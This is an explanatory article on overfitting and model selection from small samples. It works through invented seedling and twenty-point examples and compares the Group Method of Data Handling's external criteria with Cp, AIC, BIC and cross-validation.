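# Overfitting on small, unrepresentative samples: how held-out criteria choose model complexity, and where they fail

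## Small samples, model complexity and the idea of a held-out check

A statistical model is overfitted when it fits the accidents of a sample along with the pattern behind them. It then reproduces its own data closely but predicts new cases badly. The risk is greatest when data are few and the model is flexible. This is common in medicine, ecology and economics, where one more observation can require another patient with a rare disease or another year of waiting. The usual safeguard is to hold some of the data out of the fitting and test the model on them. Engineers and statisticians call this validation, cross-validation or selection by an external criterion, among other names. The check can fail, and its failures are easy to miss because the held-out score may still look good.

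### A line and a curve through ten points

Suppose a nursery wants to predict a seedling's height from its age, and measures ten greenhouse seedlings, one at each age from one to ten weeks. The data are invented, so we know that the average seedling grows exactly 2 cm a week. Individual plants differ from that average because of soil, light and measurement error, and a model given only the plant's age can't predict these differences, which are called noise. The noise variance, σ², is 1 cm² here, so a typical plant is about 1 cm taller or shorter than the average for its age.

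| Age (weeks) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average height of all such seedlings (cm) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Height of the one measured (cm) | 1.6 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 12.9 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 18.2 | 21.4 |

The nursery sees only the ages and the bottom row. A straight line fitted to those points has two coefficients, a starting height and a growth rate. Least squares, the standard fitting method, chooses the values that minimize the sum of the squared errors. For these ten plants, it gives a height of −0.31 + 2.10 × age. A ninth-degree polynomial has ten coefficients, one for each power of age from zero to nine, which is enough for it to pass through all ten points exactly.

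A model's training error is its average error on the data used to fit it, measured here as mean squared error. The line's training error is 0.75 and the polynomial's is zero, so anyone choosing by training error alone would pick the polynomial.

Between the data points, the polynomial's predictions are absurd. For a seedling one and a half weeks old it predicts 11.4 cm, where the true average is 3 cm and the line gives 2.8 cm. Half a week later its prediction falls to 5.1 cm, so the plant would have to shrink by more than half. The polynomial swings like this because it must pass through ten heights that each contain a random departure from the true average.

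The nursery cares about the true error, which is the expected error on new cases from the population where the model will be used. For new greenhouse seedlings at the same ten whole-week ages, the true error is 1.14 for the line and 1.90 for the polynomial. At the ages in between, the polynomial can do far worse, as the 11.4 cm shows. No model based on age can have a true error below 1, the noise variance. The gap between training error and true error is 0.39 for the line and 1.90 for the polynomial. The average gap over many samples of the same kind is the optimism of the training error. Optimism is the expected amount by which an error estimate falls below the error it is meant to estimate.

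The line and the polynomial differ in complexity, a model's freedom to fit data. In the simplest case, one can measure complexity by the number of estimated coefficients, s, which is 2 for the line and 10 for the polynomial. A more complex model is sometimes needed. If seedlings grew in spurts, for example, a straight line would miss the spurts however many plants the nursery measured. Choosing s is difficult because the true error is always unknown outside invented examples.

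### Small samples and unrepresentative samples

A small sample gives noisy estimates, and more data of the same kind fixes this. With ten seedlings, the line's growth rate typically differs from the true 2 cm a week by about 0.11 cm, in either direction. With a thousand seedlings, a hundred at each age, the typical difference falls to about 0.011 cm. Even the ninth-degree polynomial becomes harmless at those ten ages, because each height it has to match is now close to the average of a hundred plants, and its true error there drops to about 1.01.

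An unrepresentative sample is one whose distribution differs from that of the cases where the model will be used. Suppose the nursery's customers plant outdoors, where seedlings grow only 1.5 cm a week. The greenhouse sample then gives an estimate of the wrong growth rate, and collecting more greenhouse data only makes that estimate more precise. With unlimited greenhouse data, the line's slope would be exactly 2 cm a week. Its true error outdoors, over the same ten ages and with the same noise, would be about 10.6, while a line fitted to outdoor plants could get close to 1. Closing that gap requires a different kind of data or knowledge of how the two places differ.

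Writers on small-sample modelling often treat small samples and unrepresentative ones as the same problem. Schetinin, in *Self-Organizing Multilayered Neural Networks of Optimal Complexity*, describes an "unrepresentative learning set composed of the small number" of cases, as if the one followed from the other. A small sample does leave many possible combinations of inputs unseen, but the two problems have different remedies. Schetinin built four rules for telling apart clinically similar diseases, each from data on 11 to 36 patients with 19 to 31 variables per patient. On patients not used to build them, three of the rules made no errors and the fourth was right about 88 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the rules had not simply memorised a few patients, but weaker evidence that they would work at another hospital, because Schetinin does not report where the unseen patients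 came from.

### Training part, held-out part and final test set

A held-out check splits the sample into a training part, A, used to estimate each model's coefficients, and a held-out part, B, used to judge the models. The nursery might put the seedlings of odd ages (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 weeks) into A and those of even ages into B, fit several models on A and compare their errors on B. Fitting the noise in A does not reduce a model's error on B, because the noise there is different.

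Once we have used B to choose a model, that model's score on B is no longer an unbiased measure of its performance, because it may have won partly by luck. We therefore need a third set of data, the final test set, which is used once, after every choice has been made, to measure the chosen model. Confusingly, many authors call part B the "test set".

Criteria for choosing a model are either internal or external. An internal criterion is computed from the same data used to fit the model's coefficients. Training error is the simplest example, and adding a penalty for each coefficient keeps it internal because the penalty brings in no new data. An external criterion uses data that was not used to fit the coefficients of the model being judged. If the sample is split into parts A and B, the criterion may be the error on B of a model fitted on A (the regularity criterion), or the disagreement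 between two models of the same form, one fitted on A and one on B (the unbiasedness criterion). Medical researchers use "external validation" more strictly, to mean a test on patients from another place or time.

Stepashko (2018), in *Formation and Development of Self-Organizing Intelligent Technologies of Inductive Modeling*, explains why estimation and selection need different criteria. Fitting a model means minimising some error over its coefficients. Using the same error on the same data to choose among the fitted models selects the most complex one, because under least squares an extra coefficient never raises the training error. Splitting the data makes the two criteria different, so the most complex model is no longer chosen automatically.

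### Where external criteria came from

Stepashko was a student of Oleksiy Ivakhnenko, a control engineer in Kyiv. Ivakhnenko's *The Group Method of Data Handling* (1968) introduced a family of algorithms that build models of increasing complexity and select among them by external criteria. The English name, usually shortened to GMDH, comes from the American translation. According to Stepashko, the Ukrainian name literally means "Method of Group Using of Arguments", where the arguments are the input variables.

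The procedure is clearest in Ivakhnenko's *Polynomial Theory of Complex Systems* (1971). The modeller divides the data roughly in half, into a training part and a held-out part. For each pair of input variables, the modeller fits a second-degree polynomial with six coefficients on the training part, then scores it on the held-out part. The outputs of the best polynomials become the inputs of the next layer, where the algorithm pairs them and fits again. Ivakhnenko compared this to plant breeding, in which a breeder sows many seeds, keeps the best of the harvest, crosses them, sows again, and stops before the stock degenerates.

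The reason given there for the held-out part is that when the same data are used both to fit the coefficients and to judge the result, small changes in the data produce large changes in the coefficients, and the solutions are wrong. A polynomial with as many terms as data points fits every point exactly. With more terms than points, infinitely many polynomials do so, and none of them is useful.

The paper's main example, a model of the British economy, also shows why a final test set has to be separate. Ivakhnenko got thirteen usable points from fifteen years of data, and used ten for training and held out three. At each layer, the method generated 91 candidate polynomials and kept the 14 that did best on the three held-out points. The held-out error reached its first minimum at the sixth layer, where the complete polynomial was of degree 64. The reported error of 2.71 percent, which the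 paper calls "extremely low", comes from those same three points. Because the method used them to select polynomials at every layer, this is a held-out score, not a final test. Only one year, 1969, played no part in choosing the model, and a single year settles very little. The model predicted 0.6978 for an economic index that turned out to be 0.691. A simple cubic trend, which was one of the model's own components, gave 0.6857, which was slightly closer.

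GMDH writers trace the general idea to Stafford Beer, a British theorist of management and cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and organisms). His *Cybernetics and Management* appeared in 1959, and Metaphorum's *Stafford Beer Bibliography to January 1994* (2022) lists Russian among its ten translations. The GMDH papers call the principle "external complement" or "exterior addition", meaning that some questions about a system cannot be answered from within it and require something from outside. In modelling, this is the data withheld from fitting. According to Anastasakis and Mort's *The Development of Self-Organization Techniques in Modelling* (2001), an external criterion falls to a minimum and then rises as complexity gradually increases, and the model at the minimum is the one to choose. Training error plus a suitable penalty for each coefficient can also have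 a minimum, so a minimum alone does not prove that a criterion is external.

Statisticians were meanwhile developing cross-validation, in which each part of the sample is held out in turn and the scores are averaged, so every observation is used for both fitting and testing. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, used a generalised form of it to choose a prediction method and to assess how well the method predicts. Seymour Geisser's *The Predictive Sample Reuse Method with Applications* followed in 1975. The statistician Cosma Shalizi complains in the online notes *Cross validation* that many people credit computer scientists with the invention. Ivakhnenko, in Kyiv, was not necessarily the first to hold data back, since Stone was generalising a criterion that already existed. Ivakhnenko added an automatic search in which the held-out score guided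 every step.

### The appeal to Gödel, and the word "unbiased"

Some GMDH researchers invoke Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 as a foundation. Anastasakis and Mort attribute to it the principle that nobody can obtain a unique model from empirical data without an external complement. In *Self-Organization of the Neuron Collective of Optimal Complexity*, Schetinin and Kostunin treat the training cases as axioms. In their comparison, some candidate functions are neither provable nor refutable from these axioms. Such functions can give contradictory answers for nearly identical inputs, and new cases expose the contradictions.

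The comparison with Gödel's theorem is an analogy and proves nothing about data. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Incompleteness Theorem* states that any consistent formal system that includes the arithmetic of natural numbers contains propositions it cannot decide. A table of ten seedling heights has no rules of inference, so it is not a formal system. The claim is right that ten points do not single out one model, but this follows from the elementary fact that infinitely many curves pass through them.

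Taken strictly, the analogy would even count against the method. Adding an undecided proposition to Gödel's system as a new axiom leaves other propositions undecided, just as adding part B to part A leaves infinitely many curves through the larger set of points. In practice, an external criterion does not produce a unique model either. Schetinin lists the choices the user must still make by hand: how to divide the sample, how many candidates to keep in each layer, how to weight the criteria against each other, how much tolerance to allow before stopping, and how to break ties. Different choices can give different models from the same data. The case for held-out data has to rest on the statistics of how errors behave when the noise in B is independent of the noise in A.

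"Unbiasedness" means something different in GMDH than in statistics. To a statistician, an estimator is unbiased if its average over many samples equals the quantity it estimates. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) use the word in this sense when they call cross-validation a "nearly unbiased estimate" of the future error rate, adding that its low bias often comes with high variability. In GMDH, a model form is more "unbiased" the smaller the difference between the model fitted to A and the model fitted to B. A rule can be unbiased in the GMDH sense but not in the statistical one. For example, a rule that gives every seedling a height of 11 cm, regardless of its age or the data, is the same on both halves and so scores perfectly in GMDH, though it is 9 cm too high for the average one-week plant and 9 cm too low for the average ten-week one.

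## Why the lowest training error picks too complex a model

Under least squares, the optimism of the training error is 2σ²s/n, where σ² is the noise variance, s is the number of coefficients, and n is the number of data points. For the ten seedlings, that gives 0.4 for the straight line and 2.0 for the ninth-degree polynomial, close to the gaps in the nursery's one sample. Because optimism grows in proportion to the number of coefficients, a complex model can have the lowest training error partly because its optimism is larger.

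### Where the gap comes from

We can write the outcome of case i as yᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ, where μᵢ is the average outcome for that case's inputs and εᵢ is noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent across cases. Least squares gives a fitted value ŷᵢ for each case. If we measured every case again with the same inputs, as if the nursery grew ten more seedlings of the same ages, each new outcome yᵢ′ would have the same average μᵢ but fresh noise.

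Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University (2015) compare the two errors term by term. For an outcome that helped to fit the model, the expected squared error is

E(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = Var(yᵢ) + Var(ŷᵢ) − 2 Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) + (μᵢ − E ŷᵢ)²

The covariance term is zero for the new outcome yᵢ′, because its noise is independent of ŷᵢ, and the other terms stay the same. Training error is lower because fitting moves each ŷᵢ towards its own yᵢ. The average gap between the two errors over all n cases is (2/n) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ).

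Under least squares, every fitted value is a weighted sum of all the outcomes. If hᵢ is the weight of case i's outcome in its own fitted value, the covariance is σ²hᵢ. These n weights add up to s, because least squares projects the outcomes onto a space with s dimensions. (With s = n, every hᵢ is 1 and the model reproduces each outcome exactly, as the ninth-degree polynomial did.) The gap is therefore 2σ²s/n.

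The variances of the fitted values also add up to σ²s. If b² is the mean squared misfit that remains because the model omits useful terms, then

expected training error = b² + σ²(1 − s/n)

expected error on new outcomes = b² + σ²(1 + s/n)

A model with s coefficients fits a share s/n of the noise, which lowers the training error by σ²s/n. The fitted noise also distorts the model's predictions, raising the error on new outcomes by the same amount. The misfit b² adds equally to both errors, so it cancels from the gap between them, called the optimism. A wrong model therefore has the same optimism as a right one with the same number of coefficients.

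Other kinds of model behave similarly. In *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, Efron (1986) estimated the optimism of a two-coefficient rule for predicting whether a professional football player's field-goal kick would succeed from its distance. Fitted to 100 kicks, the rule misclassified 31 percent of them, and its estimated optimism was 1.2 percentage points. Fitted to a random 20 of those kicks, it misclassified 40 percent, and its estimated optimism was 6.6 points. The optimism grew roughly fivefold when the sample shrank to a fifth of its size, as a gap proportional to s/n would suggest.

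### Twenty points and four useful terms

An invented example with slightly more structure than the seedlings lets us compare criteria on the same case. It has n = 20 data points and a noise variance of 1. Four useful terms contribute 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.01 to the mean square of the outcome, and they enter the model in that order. Any further terms are useless. All the terms are orthogonal, so adding one doesn't change the coefficients of the others.

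| Coefficients, s | Misfit, b² | Expected training error | Expected error on new outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.27 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

In the table, training error falls with each added coefficient, while the error on new outcomes is lowest at three. Estimating each term adds σ²/n, here 0.05, to the error on new outcomes, so a term is worth including only if omitting it would add more than that. Omitting the third term would add 0.0625, so including it helps slightly. The fourth term's true coefficient isn't zero, but omitting it adds only 0.01, so the model predicts better without it. With enough data or low enough noise, including the fourth term would improve predictions.

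### Searching among useless terms

The table assumes that the modeller fixed the order of the terms in advance. Usually the modeller tries many terms and keeps those that fit best, and the formula then understates the optimism.

With normally distributed noise, a useless term lowers the training error by z²σ²/n, where z is a standard normal variable. The average of z² is 1, which gives the 0.05 per term in the table. But a search keeps the term with the largest z². The probability that z² exceeds t falls roughly like e^(−t/2). Among K useless terms, the largest z² lies near the value of t where this probability is 1/K, which is about 2 ln K. This approximation is somewhat high for moderate K. The largest z² averages 3.8 for 10 terms, 4.5 for 16 and 7.7 for 100, while 2 ln K gives 4.6, 5.5 and 9.2.

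The running example can include up to 16 useless terms. The best of them lowers the training error by about 0.23 on average, and since its true coefficient is zero, it raises the error on new outcomes by the same amount. It therefore adds 0.45 to the optimism, whereas the formula gives 0.10. The third useful term lowers the training error by only 0.11 on average, so a search by training error will usually add a useless term before it.

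According to slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, when the data guide the choice of terms, the effective number of parameters is larger than the number in the final model. For models that aren't linear in their coefficients, the parameter count may not be a reliable measure of complexity even before accounting for this selection. *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (2025) notes that statisticians have no generally accepted measure of complexity that covers all types of model and task.

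### Adding the gap back: Cp, AIC and BIC

If we know how far training error falls short on average, we can add that amount back and choose the model with the lowest corrected score. This is Mallows' Cp, which in units of squared error is

Cp = training error + 2σ̂²s/n

where σ̂² is an estimate of the noise variance. As University of Michigan's *Mallow's Cp derivation* (2024) shows, Cp estimates the error on new outcomes at the same inputs, and the argument doesn't require the true relationship to be linear. It does require a good value for σ². Modellers usually take it from the largest model they consider, and other notes from Carnegie Mellon University point out that this estimate is unbiased only if the largest model contains all the terms that matter. If it omits some, the misfit inflates σ̂² and Cp penalises complexity too heavily.

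The estimate of σ² also varies widely from sample to sample when there are few data. If the largest model in the running example has 15 coefficients, only five degrees of freedom remain for estimating σ², and the typical error of the estimate is 63 percent of σ².

Akaike's information criterion, AIC, makes the same repair for a different measure of error. It replaces squared error with the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data. Efron derives its penalty as the optimism of that measure. For least squares with normal noise, and apart from a constant,

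AIC = n ln(training error) + 2k

where k counts the estimated quantities. It equals s + 1 here, because the noise variance is one of them. AIC needs no outside value for σ², but notes from the University of Toronto justify it only in the limit of large n.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces AIC's penalty of 2k with k ln n, which is larger once n is 8 or more. It comes from a large-sample approximation to the probability of each model given the data. If the true model is among a fixed set of candidates, BIC is nearly certain to pick it as n grows, whereas AIC can still add useless terms. This is an advantage for finding out which terms are real. The advantage is less clear for prediction, since the best predictor in the running example omits a real term.

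AIC's penalty is too weak for small samples. AICc, a correction designed for regression with normal noise, adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to AIC. The next table applies each formula to the expected training errors of the running example, with σ² = 1 known for Cp. Lower is better within a column, but the columns are on different scales.

| s | Cp | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.37 | 8.8 | 9.5 | 10.8 |
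| 2 | 1.17 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 5.5 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 8.1 | 41.1 | 19.1 |
| 15 | 1.75 | 4.3 | 185.6 | 20.2 |
| 19 | 1.95 | −19.9 | undefined | 0.0 |

All four criteria do well among small models. Cp and AIC are lowest at three coefficients, AICc and BIC at two, and those two models' errors on new outcomes differ by only about 0.01. AIC fails among large models because it starts to fall again after s = 10, and at s = 15 it is lower than at s = 3. This happens because the logarithm drops ever faster as training error approaches zero. Once s exceeds n/2, another useless term lowers n ln(training error) by more than the 2 that AIC adds for it. The same happens to BIC after about s = 13. AICc avoids this because its extra term grows without limit as k approaches n − 1. A modeller with 20 points who uses AIC to choose among models with up to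 19 coefficients will therefore get one that nearly interpolates the data.

Individual samples also vary around these averages. With σ² known, Cp accepts a term when its z² is above 2. A single useless term passes this test 16 percent of the time, and the third useful term only 39 percent of the time. BIC, which requires z² above about 3, lowers these figures to 8 and 27 percent. If the modeller considers all 16 useless terms, at least one passes in 94 percent of samples under Cp and in 75 percent under BIC. Twenty points are too few to reliably identify a term as weak as the third one, and a heavier penalty accepts fewer useless terms but misses more useful ones.

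### The dispute over dividing the data

All of these scores use the whole sample for fitting. Ivakhnenko rejected this, and Anastasakis and Mort quote the rule as "no partition of the data, no GMDH". In Japan, Tamura, Kondo and Sawaragi nevertheless built a "revised GMDH" that kept the layers of polynomials but judged them on all the data, using AIC or a prediction sum of squares.

Ivakhnenko (1973), in *Problems of Complex System Modeling and Applied Mathematical Statistics*, complained that regression analysis had relied on a single mean-squared-error criterion, and proposed the error on separate data as the second criterion needed to fix a unique model. Anastasakis and Mort report another of his objections, that internal criteria need extra information about the statistics of the sample, which makes the choice more subjective. Ivakhnenko and Ivakhnenko (1995), in *The Review of Problems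 Solvable by Algorithms of the Group Method*, later allowed internal criteria for long samples with little noise, but insisted on external ones for short, noisy samples. They argued that the most accurate model for short, noisy samples is a "nonphysical" one, simpler than the true law, and that only GMDH can find it.

The running example supports half of that last argument, since the three-term model predicts better than the true four-term one. But Cp and AIC, which don't divide the data, also have their minimum at three terms, provided very large models are excluded from the AIC comparison. The need for a second criterion isn't a reason to divide the data either, since training error plus a penalty already differs from the error that least squares minimises. The objection about extra information is stronger, because Cp depends on a noise variance that is estimated badly from a small sample,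 and AIC assumes a particular distribution for the noise.

Tamura and Kondo also valued GMDH for its usefulness when data are few, but they objected to the effects of dividing a small sample. In *Studies on Revised GMDH Algorithms with Applications*, Kondo (1979) argues that the final model depends heavily on the division, that nobody can in practice find the best division for each problem, and that the information in the held-out part is not used for fitting. The revised method uses the same score to choose the terms of each polynomial, which polynomials survive each layer, and when to stop.

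Kondo tested this on thirteen points generated by the formula (0.1 + 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.4x₃)². The candidate inputs also included a fourth, irrelevant one that does not appear in the formula. Kondo measured the prediction error on ten further points.

| Method | Division of the 13 points | Error on the 10 further points |
|---|---|---|
| Basic GMDH, one layer | First 7 for fitting, last 6 held out | 30% |
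| Basic GMDH, two layers | First 7 for fitting, last 6 held out | 129% |
| Basic GMDH, one layer | Odd-numbered for fitting, even-numbered held out | 175% |
| Revised GMDH, prediction sum of squares | None | 10.8% |

The 129 percent is not good evidence against dividing the data, because the held-out error rose from 2.37 to 40.7 in the second layer, and the basic method's stopping rule would have kept the first. Kondo included the second layer to show how complexity grows. The contrast between 30 and 175 percent is more informative, because only the division changed. With the odd-numbered points, the method chose a polynomial in x₁ and the irrelevant x₄, fitting six coefficients to seven points, which left almost no extra data to average over.

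The 10.8 percent is weaker evidence for the criterion itself. The revised method also averaged two final models and chose which terms each polynomial contained, whereas the basic method always used all six. Either change could explain part of the gain. The outcomes also contained no noise beyond rounding, so the test provides little evidence about the short, noisy samples for which Ivakhnenko wanted to divide the data.

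The prediction sum of squares is leave-one-out cross-validation. It predicts each case from a model fitted to all the others and adds up the squared errors. Kondo gives a shortcut that needs only one fit, which is to divide each ordinary error yᵢ − ŷᵢ by 1 − hᵢ, square the results and add them. By the definitions of Ivakhnenko and Ivakhnenko, the criterion is internal because it uses the entire sample, but also external because no case helps to fit the model that predicts it. According to Anastasakis and Mort, Ivakhnenko accepted cross-validation as an exception where there are too few observations to divide, so the two camps were closer on this criterion than the slogan suggests. In Kondo's layered version, however, the case left out still influences its own prediction, because the inputs to later layers are polynomials already fitted to all thirteen points.

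The shortcut also shows how cross-validation relates to the penalties. Replacing each hᵢ with its average, s/n, gives a score of training error/(1 − s/n)². When s/n is small, this is close to training error × (1 + 2s/n), which is nearly the same as Cp, according to Carnegie Mellon University. *Extended definition of the optimal model*, a page on a GMDH website, likewise treats dividing the sample as an implicit penalty on complexity. In the running example, the score is 1.20, 1.19 and 1.25 for two, three and four coefficients, so it too is lowest at three. At ten coefficients it is 2.00, well above the 1.50 for new outcomes at the same inputs, because leaving a case out tests the model at an input it hasn't seen, which is harder. If the ten inputs were independent normal variables and each new case drew fresh values, the expected error would be 2.11.

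Efron compared Cp with leave-one-out cross-validation in 20 simulated trials, each of which fitted a straight line to 20 noisy points. As an estimate of the error at the same inputs, Cp had a mean squared error of 0.35 and cross-validation 1.60. Neither estimated the error at fresh inputs well, but cross-validation was more accurate, with a mean squared error of 1.47 against 1.71 for Cp. The experiment measured how accurately each method estimates error, not how often it selects the best model.

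Later work within GMDH didn't settle which criterion is best. Anastasakis and Mort describe a 1982 study of flood peaks in which the revised method did better with the plain residual sum of squares, while AIC and the prediction sum of squares led it to discard important inputs that were highly correlated with the outcome. They also cite 1994 work in which both AIC and cross-validation could identify the best model. Kondo, Ueno and Kondo (2005), in *Revised GMDH-Type Neural Networks Using AIC or PSS Criterion*, still used the undivided criteria for recognising medical images. Efron leaned towards Cp for comparing candidate models because it is the steadier estimate, but called the evidence "by no means overwhelming".

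## How noise and sample size set the best complexity

The best model in the running example has three terms because there are 20 data points and the noise variance is 1. If either number changes, the best model can change too, even though the true relationship always has four terms.

### A critical noise variance for each term

Since estimating a term adds σ²/n to the error on new outcomes, a term that contributes c to the mean square improves predictions on average only if

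c > σ²/n, or equivalently σ² < nc

The product nc is the term's critical noise variance. If the noise variance is above it, the model predicts better without the term, even if the term belongs to the true function. A useless term has a critical variance of zero, so with any noise at all the model predicts better without it.

| Term | Contribution, c | Critical variance, n = 20 | Critical variance, n = 80 |
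|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 20 | 80 |
| Second | 0.25 | 5 | 20 |
| Third | 0.0625 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Fourth | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The next table gives the expected squared error in predicting the average outcome from 20 points. This is the error on new outcomes minus σ².

| Coefficients, s | σ² = 0.1 | σ² = 1 | σ² = 4 | σ² = 10 | σ² = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
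| 1 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 1.07 | 2.57 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 1.51 | 3.76 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Best s | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

At σ² = 10, the model with the right four terms has an error of 2.00, which is worse than the 1.32 from using no terms. The gain from choosing the best model looks smaller when we measure error on new outcomes, because noise in those outcomes makes up most of the error. There, the one-term model has an error of 10.8 and the four-term model 12.0.

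Noise and sample size affect the choice only through the ratio σ²/n, so quadrupling the sample offsets a fourfold rise in noise variance. With 80 points and σ² = 4, the best model has three terms and an error of 0.16, the same as with 20 points and σ² = 1.

Some terms are worth keeping at almost any noise level. For the nursery's ten seedlings, growth with age contributes 33 cm² to the variation in height, so its critical variance is 330 cm². Plants would have to differ from the average height for their age by about 18 cm before the nursery would do better to ignore age.

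The same reasoning compares any two least-squares models. Suppose a smaller model has s₁ coefficients and misfit b₁², and a larger one has s₂ coefficients and misfit b₂². The smaller one predicts better on average when

σ² > n(b₁² − b₂²)/(s₂ − s₁)

With 20 points, the one-term model beats the true four-term model once σ² exceeds 2.15, even though the second term, taken alone, is worth including until σ² reaches 5. This is because the four-term model also includes the third and fourth terms, which add more error than they remove.

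This version doesn't require orthogonal terms. If terms are correlated, a term's contribution is what it adds to the model, so it depends on which terms are already included.

### Noise-immune modelling

Ivakhnenko and Stepashko developed the general theory in a 1985 book on the noise immunity of modelling. They took the term "noise immunity" from communications engineering, where it means an information-transmission system's ability to resist distortion by noise (*Noise immunity*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics). Similarly, a noise-immune model is one that recovers or forecasts the noise-free signal with the smallest error variance.

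Stepashko's Russian-language paper *The Method of Critical Variances as an Analytical Apparatus of the Theory of Inductive Modelling* (2008) uses critical variances to compare models of different complexity. The method shows how the best structure changes with the noise level and sample length, and it can also be used to compare selection criteria. The theory's standard for models is an "ideal criterion", which nobody can compute from real data because it requires the noise-free signal. In a simulation, the researcher knows that signal and can check how close a practical criterion comes to the ideal one.

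Stepashko summarises the theory's main result as a rule that greater uncertainty calls for a simpler model. The running example follows this rule, since its best model goes from four terms to none as the noise grows.

### Physical and non-physical models

GMDH researchers call a model with the true structure "physical" and the simpler model that forecasts better from short, noisy data "non-physical". In the running example, the two differ only in how many of the true terms they include, although the names suggest a difference in kind.

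In their 1995 review, Ivakhnenko and Ivakhnenko describe the physical model as the kind used in mathematical physics. Each object has one physical model in a given mathematical language, but it can have many non-physical models, because the best one depends on the noise and the sample length. As the sample grows, the non-physical model approaches the physical one.

A non-physical model can include terms that the physical model lacks. Ivakhnenko and Ivakhnenko allow terms found at random if they give a deeper minimum of the external criterion. Such a term might predict well because it is a proxy for a real term that the modeller never considered, or it might have lowered the criterion by chance. We can't distinguish these cases from the depth of the minimum alone.

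The review also recommends choosing a method by the noise level, measured as the model's squared forecasting error divided by the variation of the outcome around its mean. If this ratio is below 0.1 and the sample is long, the modeller can use an internal criterion to look for the physical model. If it is above 0.8, the review recommends grouping similar cases instead of using polynomials.

The upper threshold is a poor guide on its own because it does not depend on sample size. In the running example with σ² = 10, even a perfect model would score 0.88. Yet with 1,000 points, the three-term model would recover about 97 percent of the mean square of the noise-free signal.

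Without noise, no non-physical model predicts better than the physical one. Anastasakis and Mort report that the combinatorial GMDH algorithm, which tries every combination of terms, fails to produce an optimal non-physical model from exact data. The external criterion has a flat "uncertainty zone" instead of a single minimum. The zone is flat because all models that contain the four real terms predict perfectly, however many useless terms they also contain. The critical variances imply that every real term is worth including when σ² is zero, and least squares then gives each useless term a coefficient of exactly zero.

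### What the proofs cover

Stepashko writes that critical variances can be used to prove that GMDH builds models with the minimum variance of forecasting error. The algebra above supports only the narrower conclusion that the best model on average can be simpler than the true one when models are fitted by least squares, the noise is independent with equal variance, and new cases have the same inputs as the old ones.

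Some GMDH researchers accept that Akaike's approach also leads to this conclusion. The algebra assumes that the contributions and the noise variance are known, but a modeller has to choose from a single sample without knowing either. The algebra therefore doesn't show whether a particular external criterion finds the best model under those conditions.

GMDH searches usually also rely on the criterion having one minimum as complexity grows. Ivakhnenko and Ivakhnenko say theorists have proved this for the expected value of the external criterion when the data are short and noisy. When the terms are orthogonal, the expected prediction error has one minimum because the best model of each size adds terms in decreasing order of contribution. Once one term's contribution falls below σ²/n, all the later ones do too.

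Correlated terms can break this pattern. Suppose an outcome depends on light and temperature, with coefficients of 2 and −2. Each input has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.98. With 20 points and σ² = 1, the error in predicting the average outcome is 0.16 with neither input, 0.21 with one and 0.10 with both. A search that stopped at the first rise would keep neither input. According to *Extended definition of the optimal model by the theory of discriminating criteria*, the curve from a real search is also slightly wavy because the number of candidates is finite, which can cause a small error in the choice of structure.

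Much of the early case for GMDH was based on experiments. Anastasakis and Mort report that Ivakhnenko considered an experimental result proven if it was repeated many times, as in the Monte Carlo method, which estimates quantities from random trials. Repeated simulations are good evidence about the conditions they simulate, but weaker evidence about a real economy or river.

Van Zyl and colleagues, whom Anastasakis and Mort also cite, objected that the existence of a minimum doesn't explain why the model at that minimum should forecast more reliably than the others. Critical variances explain this for ordinary linear models, but less well for the later layers of layered GMDH, where the inputs are themselves fitted and a further coefficient no longer adds exactly σ²/n to the error.

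Long-range forecasts also depart from the assumptions because the usual method repeats a one-step forecast many times. After the first step, the model's inputs include its own earlier errors. Ivakhnenko and Ivakhnenko warn that accuracy falls with each step and that some models begin to oscillate. A model that is best one step ahead may therefore be a poor choice for ten steps ahead. Anastasakis and Mort found that GMDH was often inaccurate in long-range prediction. The causes Ivakhnenko listed include overcomplicated models and too little variety among the candidate functions.

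### The noisy channel, and noise ten times the signal

In the early 1980s, according to Stepashko, Ivakhnenko compared building a model from noisy data to receiving a signal through a noisy channel. The true relationship corresponds to the message, and the modeller to the receiver. The "ideal criterion" drew on the work of the Soviet engineer Vladimir Kotelnikov, whose *The Theory of Optimum Noise Immunity* includes the problem of recovering a transmitted parameter's value from a noisy signal, which is close to estimating a coefficient.

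GMDH writers also appeal to Claude Shannon's theorem on noisy channels, though it fits less naturally. Under the theorem, a sender can transmit almost without error, up to a maximum rate, by encoding the message suitably. But relationships in nature aren't encoded to protect them from noise, and a modeller who has already collected the data can't choose a better code. The theorem also doesn't imply that a simpler model forecasts better. That result comes from comparing a term's contribution with the error added by estimating it, which requires no information theory.

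Shannon's work is more useful as a limit on what any method can learn. *Communication in the Presence of Noise* derives formulas for the maximum rate of transmission through different kinds of noise. When the noise is normally distributed and independent between measurements, the maximum is ½ log₂(1 + signal power/noise power) bits per measurement.

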